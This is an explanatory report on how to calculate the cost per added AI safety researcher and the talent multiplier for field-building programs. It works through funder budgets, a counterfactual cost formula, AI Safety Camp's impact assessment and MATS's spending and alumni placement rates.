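# Cost per placed AI safety researcher and the talent multiplier claimed for field-building

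## What the cost and multiplier figures measure

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. Field-building aims to increase the number or ability of the people who do this work. Field-builders run training fellowships, organise student groups or advise graduates on their careers. The safety work itself, such as studying how language models deceive their users, is called direct work.

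Field-builders tend to justify their budgets with a cost figure and a multiplier. The cost figure is the money, and sometimes senior researchers' time, spent to produce one more person in the field. The multiplier is how many times over a field-builder makes up for the direct work they could have done themselves. Both are ratios with mostly estimated inputs, so one program can honestly report figures that differ severalfold.

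### The programs and who pays for them

According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. The programs that bring newcomers into the field vary considerably in length and cost.

Courses are the lightest kind of program. BlueDot Impact, for example, teaches the main arguments about AI risk online. Bootcamps drill technical skills over a few weeks. ARENA, which is for engineers, lasts four to five weeks in London and covers travel, accommodation and meals, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026). Camps such as AI Safety Camp put participants into teams, each with a research project. Mentored fellows spend months doing research under an established researcher. MATS, the best known mentored fellowship,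 runs for 12 weeks full time in Berkeley or London, with an optional extension of 6 to 12 months. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley lasts five months, and SPAR offers mentoring remotely. Larkin calls mentored programs the most common route into a research role from outside the field. Field-building also includes university groups, conferences, shared offices and career advice, but it is much harder to say who took part in these.

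Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal, who works on its capacity-building team (capacity-building is the funder's term for field-building), writes that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team's 11 staff make up a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking capacity, and its grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours. The $150 million pays for events and public writing as well as training, and the team's remit also covers global catastrophes other than those from AI, so dividing the total by the number of new researchers would not give the cost per researcher.

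For comparison, Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a MATS page advertising fellowships on that team. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a combined total for technical safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says the funder is on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

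Other donors are smaller but growing. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasts that Longview Philanthropy's giving will rise from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation's from nothing to $250 million. Its table covers all AI safety giving, relies on best guesses and counts some money twice. If the rows are added up, Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total for 2025 and a little over half of the forecast for 2026.

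Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that there are perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers and expects them soon to direct more than $1 billion a year. At $1 billion, that averages $17 million to $33 million each. A grantmaker deciding how to divide that much among fellowships, courses and conferences has an obvious use for a single number that ranks them.

Development economists have long worked with such numbers. *Cost-Effectiveness and Welfare Analysis*, from the poverty research centre J-PAL, describes cost-effectiveness analysis as reducing complex programs to a ratio of costs to impacts, which allows comparison between programs that pursue the same outcome. *Clarifying Cost-Effectiveness Assumptions for Graduation Across Funders and Implementers* (2026), an IPA paper on anti-poverty programs, warns that funders and implementers can reach very different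 conclusions about the same program when they do not share their assumptions. AI safety programs have no agreed set of assumptions, and few publish a full cost per outcome.

Much of the public case for field-building comes from its main funder and from organisations that funder supports. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* discloses that Coefficient Giving is the organisation's primary funder. The claims may still be right, but these funding ties are a reason to recalculate the figures from their inputs.

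### From participants to added researchers

Cost per participant is a program's spending divided by the number of people who took part. It is easy to calculate but of limited use, since a participant may finish the course and return to their old job. Cost per placement divides the same spending by the number of participants who later work in AI safety, whether or not the program was the reason. Sources differ on whether independent research, internships and work at AI companies count as placements.

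A counterfactual placement is one that would not have happened without the program, and the counterfactual share is the fraction of placements that are counterfactual. Dividing the program's cost by counterfactual placements alone gives a higher and more informative cost per placement. That figure still needs a correction for replacement, the possibility that someone equally good would have filled the graduate's role and done the same work.

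With all the corrections in place, the cost per added researcher is:

(cash + mentor hours × value of an hour) / (participants × placement rate × counterfactual share × share of roles not otherwise filled equally well)

The numerator should be the fully loaded cost, meaning all the resources the program uses, including stipends, staff, housing, computing, follow-on funding and donated time. The stipend alone understates this cost. LASR Labs, a 13-week research program in London, pays participants £15,000, according to Larkin, and also provides food, office space and travel support. Mentoring needs a separate term because the accounts omit the hours that mentors donate.

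A hypothetical program has 100 participants, $1 million in cash costs and 2,000 hours of mentoring. Valuing the mentoring at $150 an hour adds $300,000, for a total cost of $1.3 million. Fifty participants go on to work in AI safety. Of those, 40% would not have done so without the program, but someone equally good would otherwise have filled half of their roles.

| What goes in the denominator | People | Cost per person |
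|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | $13,000 |
| Placements | 50 | $26,000 |
| Counterfactual placements | 20 | $65,000 |
| Counterfactual placements in roles not otherwise filled equally well | 10 | $130,000 |

The director of this program could truthfully advertise $20,000 per placement by leaving out the mentors' time and stopping at the second row. The figure in the last row is six and a half times as high. A stricter definition of placement would also raise the cost per placement. If half of the 50 were interns or independent researchers and the director left them out, it would double to $52,000.

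The dollar value assigned to a mentor's hour is partly a judgment call. Two thousand hours is about one person's working year, so $150 an hour amounts to a salary of $300,000. 80,000 Hours notes that AI firms can pay employees millions of dollars. For a mentor who could earn $1 million a year, an hour is worth about $500, which raises the hypothetical program's total to $2 million and its last row to $200,000. Salary may be the wrong measure if the mentor gives up research that hardly anyone else could do.

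The counterfactual share is harder to measure because it depends on what graduates would have done without the program, which nobody can observe. Programs that estimate it usually ask the graduates. Selective admissions make the estimate harder still. Larkin cites a May 2026 roadmap on the forum LessWrong that puts acceptance rates at roughly 3 to 10% for the selective full-time programs and closer to 20% for part-time remote ones. A program that admits the best 5% of applicants can expect many of them to do well without its help, so selectivity may lower its counterfactual share even as it raises its placement rate. This doesn't necessarily happen, because strong applicants also have the best offers from outside the field and might have taken them without the program.

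A single program also doesn't usually determine someone's career. One person Bergal describes found 80,000 Hours through an internet search, joined a student group at Oxford, spent a summer on the ERA fellowship in Cambridge and then another at GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. All four could list this person as a success, so adding up their lists would count one person four times. A fairer method gives each program partial credit. If a course makes ten people each ten percentage points more likely to enter the field, it has produced one counterfactual placement on average, even though no particular graduate can be identified as that placement.

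The evidence on replacement is mixed. An 80,000 Hours guide reports that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, that only a small fraction of them have what the employer wants, and that the best candidate is often significantly better than the second best. If so, few graduates who win such jobs are replaceable. But the same guide cites an estimate by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that programs will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 but only around 300 fellows for other kinds of work. The field had just over a thousand full-time people in 2025, so 2,000 fellows would exceed a year's new jobs unless the field is growing extraordinarily fast or many fellows attend more than one program. Replacement is therefore probably more common in junior research than in management or operations.

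The formula also counts a placement as worth nothing if someone else would have filled the job, which tends to overstate the cost per researcher. A graduate who is somewhat better than the runner-up still adds the difference between them, even if that is less than a whole researcher. The runner-up may also take another AI safety job that would have stayed empty, in which case the field still grows by one.

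Small disagreements about these two shares compound because the shares are multiplied together. For the invented program, with its $1.3 million cost and 50 placements, an optimist who sets the counterfactual share at 80% and ignores replacement gets $32,500 per added researcher. A pessimist who sets the share at 10% and thinks an equally good candidate was available for three roles in four gets $1.04 million.

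### Arriving sooner

So far, the formula has treated each placement as either counterfactual or not, but many programs mainly help people start sooner. One grantmaker whom Bergal quotes says a career grant and a fellowship gave them a much faster start, but that they would probably have had a career in AI governance anyway. The formula gives a program no credit for such a person.

Counting years of work instead of people fixes this. In the invented program, 30 of the 50 placed participants would have entered the field anyway. If the program brought each of them in a year early, it gained 30 years of work. If the 20 counterfactual entrants each stay for ten years, they add 200 years before any correction for replacement. Earlier entry then accounts for about an eighth of the total. If only the next three years matter, the 20 new entrants add 60 years and earlier entry accounts for a third.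 The value of getting people in early therefore depends heavily on a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, which is unrelated to the program. Coefficient Giving takes seriously the possibility that it will arrive within the next few years.

### Average and marginal cost

All the costs above are averages, calculated as total spending divided by total people. A funder deciding whether to enlarge a program needs the marginal cost, which is the cost of adding one more participant. ARM Fund, which funds work on AI risk, makes the same distinction in *Our grantmaking process*, where it says it considers what additional money would do, not only the cost-effectiveness of existing work.

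Marginal cost is often lower than average cost, because the office and core staff are already in place. *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a cash-transfer program in Nigeria that was about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell had expected. This was partly because central staff costs were spread over more people as the program grew, and partly because the Nigerian currency fell. Kairos, which runs SPAR, says it deliberately built programs "with low marginal cost per participant".

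However, an extra participant can cost less than average even when an extra placement does not. Suppose that $600,000 of the invented program's cash costs are fixed and the rest come to $4,000 per participant. With 20 hours of mentoring at $150 an hour, participant number 101 costs $7,000, a little over half the average of $13,000. But the program would otherwise have turned this person away, and the mentor may be someone it would not otherwise have asked. If applicants at that margin have a 25% chance of a placement instead of 50%, the marginal cost per placement is $28,000, slightly above the average of $26,000.

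### The talent multiplier

The talent multiplier is the direct work (research or policy) that a field-builder adds through others, divided by the direct work that the field-builder gave up. The work added needs the same discounts as before, for recruits who would have come anyway and for roles that others would have filled just as well. The multiplier doesn't include money spent, so it can be high even when the cost per researcher is also high. If five field-builders spend $10 million to add ten researchers as good as themselves, the multiplier is two and the cost per added researcher is $1 million.

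## AI Safety Camp: $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher

AI Safety Camp is one of the few field-building programs with a published estimate of the cost of adding a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. Teams of newcomers work on projects for about three months. The first edition took place in 2018, and the camp moved online when the pandemic began during its fourth edition. Participants can fit it around a job or a degree. The 2026 edition asked for 10 hours a week, according to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*.

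In the camp's current format, a research lead proposes each project, recruits the team and works alongside it. Research leads don't have to be established researchers, so the camp doesn't compete with MATS for a small pool of well-known mentors. The first eight editions had 251 participants, according to the organisers' December 2023 funding appeal, *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*.

Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, estimated that 5–10% of participants became researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. The camp's organisers paid Arb, a research firm, $10,000 to do the assessment. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp. Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, investigated independently, but Yagudin, Leech and the two organisers could comment before publication.

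One of those organisers, Remmelt Ellen, agreed that this was reason to treat the findings with some caution. He said so in the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), an appeal for donations he wrote with his co-organiser, Linda Linsefors. Leech, one of the evaluator's directors, is also one of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal to their career. The cost estimate, however, rests mainly on a separate check of participants' careers.

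### Who counted as a new researcher

Holton and Yagudin model a field's productivity as the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, individual productivity and how well they are matched to projects. Only the number of researchers can grow without limit, and a short camp probably doesn't change the other three for long, so they value the camp by the people it adds to the field. They assume that more safety research is good and that the camp does no harm.

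They surveyed participants from every edition and got 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. Four respondents (17%) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend). Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer surveys, so 17% is probably too high. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, the rate falls to 4 in 249, or 1.6%.

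To get around this problem, Arb looked up the careers of 101 participants from camps 4 to 6, which were all online and old enough for careers to have developed. Twenty-one people (20.8%) had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, excluding the camp project and its follow-ups. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. Holton preferred this figure to the survey's and widened it to 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

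In the cost formula, 21 in 101 is a rough placement rate and 8 in 21, or 38%, is the counterfactual share. The estimate does not correct for replacement, and it is imprecise because it is based on only eight people. A standard 95% confidence interval around 8 in 101, which the assessment does not calculate, runs from about 4% to 15% and covers only sampling error.

It is harder to tell who would have stayed out of the field without the camp. Arb inferred this from people's backgrounds, but someone with no research experience might have entered the field anyway. Holton and Yagudin warn that the camp draws people already interested in AI safety, so some who seem to have changed course may have already been moving into the field. Eight of the 24 survey respondents said they had begun the move before the camp.

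The method can also undercount, because it misses people who went into policy or operations and never published, and excludes experienced AI researchers who switched to safety because of the camp. It also doesn't count the benefit of people entering the field sooner. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote on the Manifund fundraising page *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that without the camp he would probably have found a job in the field at least a year later, and plausibly never. JJ Hepburn, who later helped organise the camp, estimated his own gain at 18 months or more.

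A head count also treats all new researchers as equal. Thomas Kwa, a critic in the discussion of Ellen and Linsefors's appeal, argued that a few people produce most of the valuable research, so evaluators should measure the total value of alumni's work. Linsefors agreed that this matters and said the camp had some very successful alumni, but she was less certain how many of them would have succeeded anyway. Holton and Yagudin named Fabien Roger, at Redwood Research, as typical of the eight and Alex Mallen, at EleutherAI, as apparently the most impactful, but they did not try to assess research quality.

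### From a conversion rate to a cost

Holton and Yagudin based the budget on the $60,000 to $300,000 a year that the organisers had proposed for future camps. They assumed about 100 participants a year, not counting research leads. The number of participants had risen from 32 in the fourth edition to 130 in the ninth. At a conversion rate of 5–10%, 100 participants yield five to ten new researchers.

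| Annual budget | Cost per new researcher if 5% convert | Cost per new researcher if 10% convert |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The headline range runs between the middle two of these four results. It pairs the small budget with the low conversion rate and the large budget with the high one. That would be reasonable if a better-funded camp converted people at a higher rate, but Holton and Yagudin give no evidence that it does. Without that assumption, the range is $6,000 to $60,000, a tenfold difference instead of a 2.5-fold one.

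The two budgets also describe different camps. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10* sets out a budget version at $58,000 and a normal version at $313,000, which Holton and Yagudin appear to have rounded. The budget version pays two organisers $7,000 a month each for four months and spends $2,000 on software. The organisers get the teams started and then leave them to work on their own, and nobody receives a stipend. The normal version pays three organisers for six months and adds $185,000 in stipends, at $1,500 for each research lead and $1,000 for each team member. It plans for 120 team members. With that number and the exact budget, it would cost $26,000 to $52,000 per new researcher.

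A bigger weakness is that the costs come from planned camps and the conversion rate from past ones. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the assessment, objected that the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be treated as one program. Holton replied that this was why he trusted the data from the three online camps most. But the research-lead format began after those three camps, and Leech himself thought the result probably doesn't generalise.

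Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, made a similar point in a comment that a reader copied into the discussion of Ellen and Linsefors's appeal. He thought well of the fund's grants to the early camps but recommended against another grant. He found the newer research leads much weaker and was unexcited by almost all of their projects, so he did not want to rely on the earlier record. Bushnaq, who donated €5,000 to the camp, disagreed. After a brief look, he thought the new projects were no worse on average than those in his own edition, even though established mentors had proposed the earlier ones. Neither man had conversion data for the new format.

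Actual spending on camps 4 to 6 would be a better basis for calculating the cost of the eight researchers, but the assessment doesn't include it. Ellen recalled in the Manifund comments that the fourth camp had a very small budget and that the organisers received $120,000 in grants the following year. If each of the three camps had cost $120,000, the cost per researcher would have been $45,000. A cheaper fourth camp would lower that figure, so the actual cost may well fall within the published range.

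None of these figures includes the value of participants' time. At 10 hours a week for 13 weeks, 100 participants put in 13,000 hours, or about six and a half working years. That is 1,300 to 2,600 hours for each of the five to ten new researchers, and most of it comes from people who do not join the field because of the camp. Valuing every hour at a full salary would overstate the cost, because some of the hours produce useful research and some participants would otherwise have been idle. Even at $10 an hour, their time would add $13,000 to $26,000 per new researcher, about as much as the headline cost. Research leads' time would be an additional cost.

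### Upskilling grants and existing researchers

Holton and Yagudin found no estimate of counterfactual researchers for MATS or any similar program, so they compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. Grants that mentioned upskilling (learning the skills for safety research) paid an average salary of $53,000 a year. Even on the generous assumption that every such grant creates a researcher who would otherwise not have succeeded, the camp looked cheaper at $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

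That assumption favours the grants. If only half of the recipients became researchers because of their grants, each new researcher would cost $106,000. However, $53,000 is an annual rate, and grants can be shorter than a year. A six-month grant at that rate would cost $26,500, which is within the camp's range. The camp's most pessimistic figure, $60,000, is more than the cost of a full year. The comparison therefore favours the camp only if most upskilling grants are long or many recipients would have become researchers without them, and the assessment doesn't establish either.

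The grants and the camp also serve people at different points in their careers. One alumnus, commenting on the assessment, described leaving his job, spending four months on his camp project and studying, attending MATS twice, and then doing independent research on a grant. The cost of his path into the field includes all of those steps, and the camp was probably the cheapest.

Holton and Yagudin next asked whether a funder should create new researchers or pay for more work from existing ones. They compared a year of an existing researcher's time, at about $80,000, with one new researcher, at about $40,000. They don't explain why the second figure is higher than their headline range, but it is close to the $38,000 implied by the measured 7.9% and the $300,000 budget.

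The camp's value to a funder depends largely on who pays the new researcher afterwards. If a university or company does, the original funder gets all of the later research for the cost of the training. If the same funder pays, five years of work from the new researcher costs $440,000, compared with $400,000 from someone already in the field. The cost of the camp then hardly matters, and the funder should care mostly about whether the newcomer's projects are better than the ones they displace. One commenter pointed out, and Holton accepted, that the displaced projects would be the weakest ones the funder would otherwise have supported.

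Holton tentatively thought that creating a researcher this way is slightly more valuable than funding a typical safety project, but said this depends heavily on one's views about AI safety and on the quality of the researchers. If the field lacks money more than people, extra researchers will not advance it. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that this was a false choice, because a funder can't pay good independent researchers whom nobody has trained. He thought training and mentorship were the tightest constraint, followed by money. Linsefors was less sure, but said that if Kidd was right, both the camp and MATS should get more funding.

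### The remark that the camp is 50 times cheaper than MATS

The assessment came out a day before organisers Ellen and Linsefors appealed for donations. In the discussion of the appeal, Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in the camp's 2021–22 edition, wrote that the camp had less impact than MATS but was "probably about ~50x cheaper". He said he had not researched the question. William Kiely multiplied the $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher by 50, which gave $600,000 to $1.5 million for MATS, and asked whether Hobbhahn still believed the ratio.

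Linsefors replied that Hobbhahn must have meant the cost per participant. She put the camp's at $600 to $3,000, which is the two budgets divided by 100 participants, and guessed that MATS spent around $50,000 per person, including stipends. On her numbers, MATS would cost 17 to 83 times as much per participant, so "50x" is a fair guess for a camp without stipends but too high for one that pays them. Hobbhahn may instead have meant total budgets, since he had just compared the two programs' impact "even without normalizing for participants".

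The ratio between the two programs' costs per participant applies to their costs per researcher only if both have the same conversion rate. The camp's is 5–10%. In a hypothetical example where MATS spent $50,000 per fellow and half of its fellows were researchers it had added to the field, each added researcher would cost $100,000, or three to eight times the camp's figure. A program that selects hard and trains people full time can easily have a conversion rate several times the camp's, which would shrink the gap in cost per researcher accordingly.

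Commenting on Holton and Yagudin, Kidd doubted that conversion was the right measure for MATS. He wrote that much of the program's value came from speeding up people who might have entered the field anyway. Since some researchers pass through both MATS and the camp, he proposed judging each program by how well it performs its own stage of training. Holton agreed that MATS was the next step for many camp participants. He said this made the programs complements rather than substitutes, so their costs per researcher can't be cleanly compared.

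If the camp and MATS are complements, each is worth more when the other has room for more people. Money given to the camp may be wasted if its best graduates can't find further training, and MATS would have fewer good applicants if nobody ran introductory programs. A low cost per researcher at the camp is therefore no reason to move money there from MATS. Linsefors disliked the pipeline picture because people's careers are less linear than that. For example, one person who had led a project came back the next year as a participant in someone else's. She still thought the two programs did different jobs, with MATS investing a lot in a few people and the camp a little in many.

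In the comments, Holton also converted his estimate into research years per million dollars, the unit used in the Center for AI Safety's models. After another reader corrected his first result, he cut it by more than three-quarters.

### Funding and results since 2024

The camp has been hard to fund despite its low cost. Some of its earlier grants came from money connected to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and the organisers froze $255,000 in case they had to return it. Ellen and Linsefors ran the ninth edition as volunteers. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, they had $99,000 left from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn on grants, but it was reserved for stipends. The budget range, published while the ninth edition was under way, therefore describes what the organisers hoped to spend.

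The camp's tenth edition ran on $103,000. The crowdfunding site Manifund lists $65,500 from its own donors, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's early grants. The edition had 32 projects. If each had five participants, as in the ninth edition, the camp raised about $640 per participant. At the old conversion rate of 5–10%, that is $6,400 to $12,900 per new researcher, mostly below the $12,000 to $30,000 estimate. However, nobody has measured whether that rate still holds.

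For the eleventh edition, the organisers asked for $40,000 to host 25 projects, $70,000 to host 35, or $300,000 to host 40 with stipends. Going from 25 to 35 projects costs $3,000 per extra project. Going from 35 to 40 costs $46,000 per extra project, because nearly all of that money goes on stipends. For a funder who cares about cost per new researcher, this last step is worth paying for only if stipends bring in better people or keep more of them in the field. Chris Leong, who led a project, said that his stipend had eased his money worries and let him concentrate on the work. Tristan Williams, another research lead, thought it reasonable to doubt whether stipends make sense but wanted donors to pay the organisers.

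The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a later, larger sum of $200,000 for the camp, of which $110,000 was a pledge to match other people's donations. Only one of the round's three groups of evaluators recommended funding the camp. That group included Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer whose praise the camp quotes in its appeals. The eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026 with 27 projects. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen puts the twelfth edition's basic operating costs at $126,000, about twice those of the old budget version, and asks for up to $180,000 so that the organisers can plan further ahead.

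By early 2025, according to Manifund, the organisers knew of 43 jobs in AI safety and 10 new organisations among alumni. They also counted $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began at the camp, up from roughly $600,000 in the assessment. Two projects received about two-thirds of that money, and Ellen leads one of them. None of these figures allow for what alumni would have done anyway. If the 43 jobs belong to 43 different people from the first eight editions, 17% of participants found one. Multiplying by the 38% counterfactual share from Arb's tracking gives between 6% and 7%, which is consistent with 5–10%. This is a loose check because the organisers' list leaves out PhD students and independent researchers.

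Holton wanted to repeat the analysis on the eighth edition, which was large and had a single format. Linsefors said in January 2024 that Arb would publish a second report, with interviews of the most successful alumni that included questions about how much credit each program deserved. That report does not seem to have appeared, and the 5–10% figure is still based on people who attended camps 4 to 6.

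## MATS: dollars per fellow and per researcher placed

MATS is far more selective and intensive than AI Safety Camp, and it covers its fellows' living costs. MATS doesn't publish a cost per researcher added to the field, but it and its funders have published enough about its spending and alumni to allow a rough estimate.

### How the fellowship works

Applicants first choose a broad area, such as experiments on AI models or policy, and then apply to "streams", each with its own research agenda and one or more mentors. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS's analysis of its selection process. A language model screened out those clearly below the bar, and further scoring reduced the pool to about 600. Mentors then ranked the applicants to their own streams, and about 120 people received offers, or about one in 18 applicants.

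Fellows normally commit 40 hours a week, including at least one hour with their mentor, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan the project and get past obstacles. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 volunteer mentors.

About two weeks after the main program, fellows can begin an extension in Berkeley, in London or remotely to finish the work they started. Participants in the 2024 extension told MATS that ten weeks had been enough to build momentum but not to get publishable results. That extension lasted four months, and fellows had to find their own funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). MATS now funds extensions of 6 to 12 months.

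### The cost of an additional fellow

MATS reported on Manifund that donations there paid for 8.5 additional fellows in the winter 2023–24 program, at $22,400 each. It expected to need $24,400 per additional fellow the following summer. In late 2024, Kidd, the program's co-executive director, asked donors for $35,000 per additional fellow for summer 2025.

The $35,000 excludes staff time, according to the Manifund page. When MATS wrote that page, it had eight full-time staff and had just hosted 60 fellows in a program that runs twice a year. If each employee cost $150,000 a year (an assumed figure), staff would add $10,000 per fellow. The resulting $45,000 is close to the $50,000 that Linsefors guessed when she compared MATS with AI Safety Camp.

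The $35,000 also appears to leave out the extension and some research expenses, which had separate grants. In June 2024 the program's main funder gave $3.4 million for the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programs (Open Philanthropy, *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, 2024). The winter cohort then received another $660,000 for research costs (Good Ventures, *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses*, 2024) and $2.3 million for extensions (Good Ventures, *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*, 2025). A separate organisation, AI Safety Support, paid the fellows' stipends (MATS, *Frequently Asked Questions*), and Open Philanthropy funded its work on MATS separately, so these grants don't show the whole cost.

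### The two-year grant

Coefficient Giving's largest known grant to MATS, awarded in May 2025, is about $23.6 million over two years. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists a payment of $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving in July 2025. This is almost exactly half of the grant, so it was probably the first of two annual instalments.

The number of fellows this money covers is an estimate. While raising money for 2026, Kidd wrote that MATS supported 100 fellows twice a year, and that it needed more money to expand cohorts to 120 and add a third program each autumn. At 100 fellows per cohort, the grant would cover 400 fellows at an average of $59,000 each. If it also had to fund the expansion to 120 per cohort, it would cover 480 at $49,000 each.

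The alumni count supports the lower number of fellows. MATS reported a total of 446 fellows when it advertised the summer 2026 program and 631 alumni when it advertised winter 2027. Two cohorts finished in between, averaging about 93 new alumni each.

The grant is probably too small to pay for both the main program and the extension. At $35,000 each, 200 fellows a year would use $7 million of the $11.8 million instalment, leaving $4.8 million. If 150 of them took the shortest extension at the 2026 stipend, their stipends alone would cost $6.9 million. MATS also lists $3.6 million from Coefficient Giving in September 2025, without stating its purpose, which would more than cover the $2.1 million shortfall. Together, the two payments come to about $77,000 for each of 200 fellows.

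### Terms announced in 2026

MATS raised the stipend, and especially the computing budget, across the three cohorts it advertised for 2026 and early 2027. The table converts monthly rates into totals for the main program. The computing figures are upper limits.

| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | about $11,500 | about $18,400 |
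| Winter 2027, non-technical | 12 weeks | about $17,700 | up to about $22,100 |
| Winter 2027, technical | 12 weeks | about $17,700 | up to about $44,200 |

A technical fellow in winter 2027 can therefore cost nearly $62,000 in stipend and computing, before housing, meals, travel and office space. In the older figures, the stipend was $14,400 of the $35,000 marginal cost, which left about $20,600 for everything else. If a technical fellow uses half of the computing budget, adding that $20,600 to the new stipend and computing gives an estimate of about $60,000. This is close to the $59,000 average from the two-year grant, though the $60,000 excludes staff costs and the grant average may include them.

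The extension can cost more than the main program. It pays a stipend of $7,680 a month, or $46,000 to $92,000 over 6 to 12 months. The terms MATS announced for autumn 2026 also allow $8,000 a month for computing. A fellow who used all of it would cost $94,000 to $188,000 in total. An earlier grant suggests such amounts are plausible. Longterm Wiki, a database of grant records, lists $709,567 in October 2024 to let up to 10 MATS mentors and scholars continue their research, or at least $71,000 each.

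MATS's summer 2026 advertisement says that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, and the autumn one says that over 80% receive an extension. The winter 2027 advertisement says that over 80% of those who apply are successful. Since not everyone applies, 75% is the safer figure for the whole cohort. If the average extension lasts nine months and uses half of the computing budget, it costs about $105,000 per participant, or $79,000 averaged over all fellows. The main program and extension together then cost about $139,000 per fellow.

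### Where alumni work

In spring 2026, MATS advertised that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. By late summer, it advertised 75% for those who graduated before 2026. If about 200 of the 446 fellows graduated in 2025 and the rate for earlier alumni did not change, roughly 69% of the 2025 graduates were working in the field. They had had less time to find jobs, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that MATS had become less effective.

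The advertisements don't define work in AI safety or security. With the extension, someone who finished the main program in August 2025 could still have been on a MATS stipend a year later. If MATS counts people on the extension as working in the field, some of its placements are people it is still paying.

The program's 2024 alumni impact analysis is more detailed, but only 46% of alumni answered its survey. Of those, 78% were working on alignment. The rate for all alumni would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, and 90% if all of them were. The true rate is probably well inside those limits, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

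The same analysis has a second figure of 78%, which is easy to confuse with the placement rate. It is the share of respondents who said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Someone who owes their first paper to MATS could still have been certain to enter the field without it, so the figure doesn't measure the program's effect on careers. Combining "possibly" with "probably" also makes the figure hard to use, since a respondent who saw a one-in-five chance that the paper would not have happened could reasonably have answered "possibly".

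MATS followed up with participants in its 2024 extension about five months after it ended and found their careers less settled. Of the 36 participants, 18 responded. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work and three were unemployed. Six of the 18 were independent researchers, so the placement rate depends heavily on whether they count as placed. The sample is tiny, but mentors had endorsed these participants for further research, and MATS had turned down 28% of applicants. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, and MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so.

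In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again and got 123 replies, a little over a quarter of the 446 people who had taken part by the end of that year. The published table covers 106 respondents from the more recent cohorts. The share at AI safety organisations ranges from 83% to 100% by cohort, with an average of about 95% when weighted by cohort size, but the written summary of the same data gives "50–80%+". The table also puts about 81% at leading AI companies. Some people may count under both headings, but that much overlap seems inconsistent with other evidence about where alumni work, so the categories may not match their labels. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact.

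The survey is more useful on how MATS helps. Thirty-two respondents credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger résumé or a reference may only help a fellow win a job that another good candidate would have taken. Both also help employers choose well among many applicants.

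### Cost per placement

At the 2024 marginal cost of $35,000 per fellow and an 80% placement rate, MATS spends $43,750 per placement. If half of the placed fellows would have entered the field anyway, the cost per counterfactual placement is $87,500. The table repeats the calculation with the 2026 estimates and the more recent placement rate of 75%.

| Costs included | Per fellow | Per placement | Per counterfactual placement if half would have come anyway |
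|---|---|---|---|
| Additional fellow, 2024 figure | $35,000 | $43,750 | $87,500 |
| Main program, 2026 estimate | $60,000 | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| Main program and extension, 2026 estimate | $139,000 | $185,000 | $371,000 |

None of these figures includes mentors' time or a correction for replacement. The first row also assumes that additional fellows do as well as the rest of the cohort. If 60% of them were placed, each placement would cost $58,000. MATS turns away so many people that the next few on the list may be nearly as good, but it has not published separate results for them.

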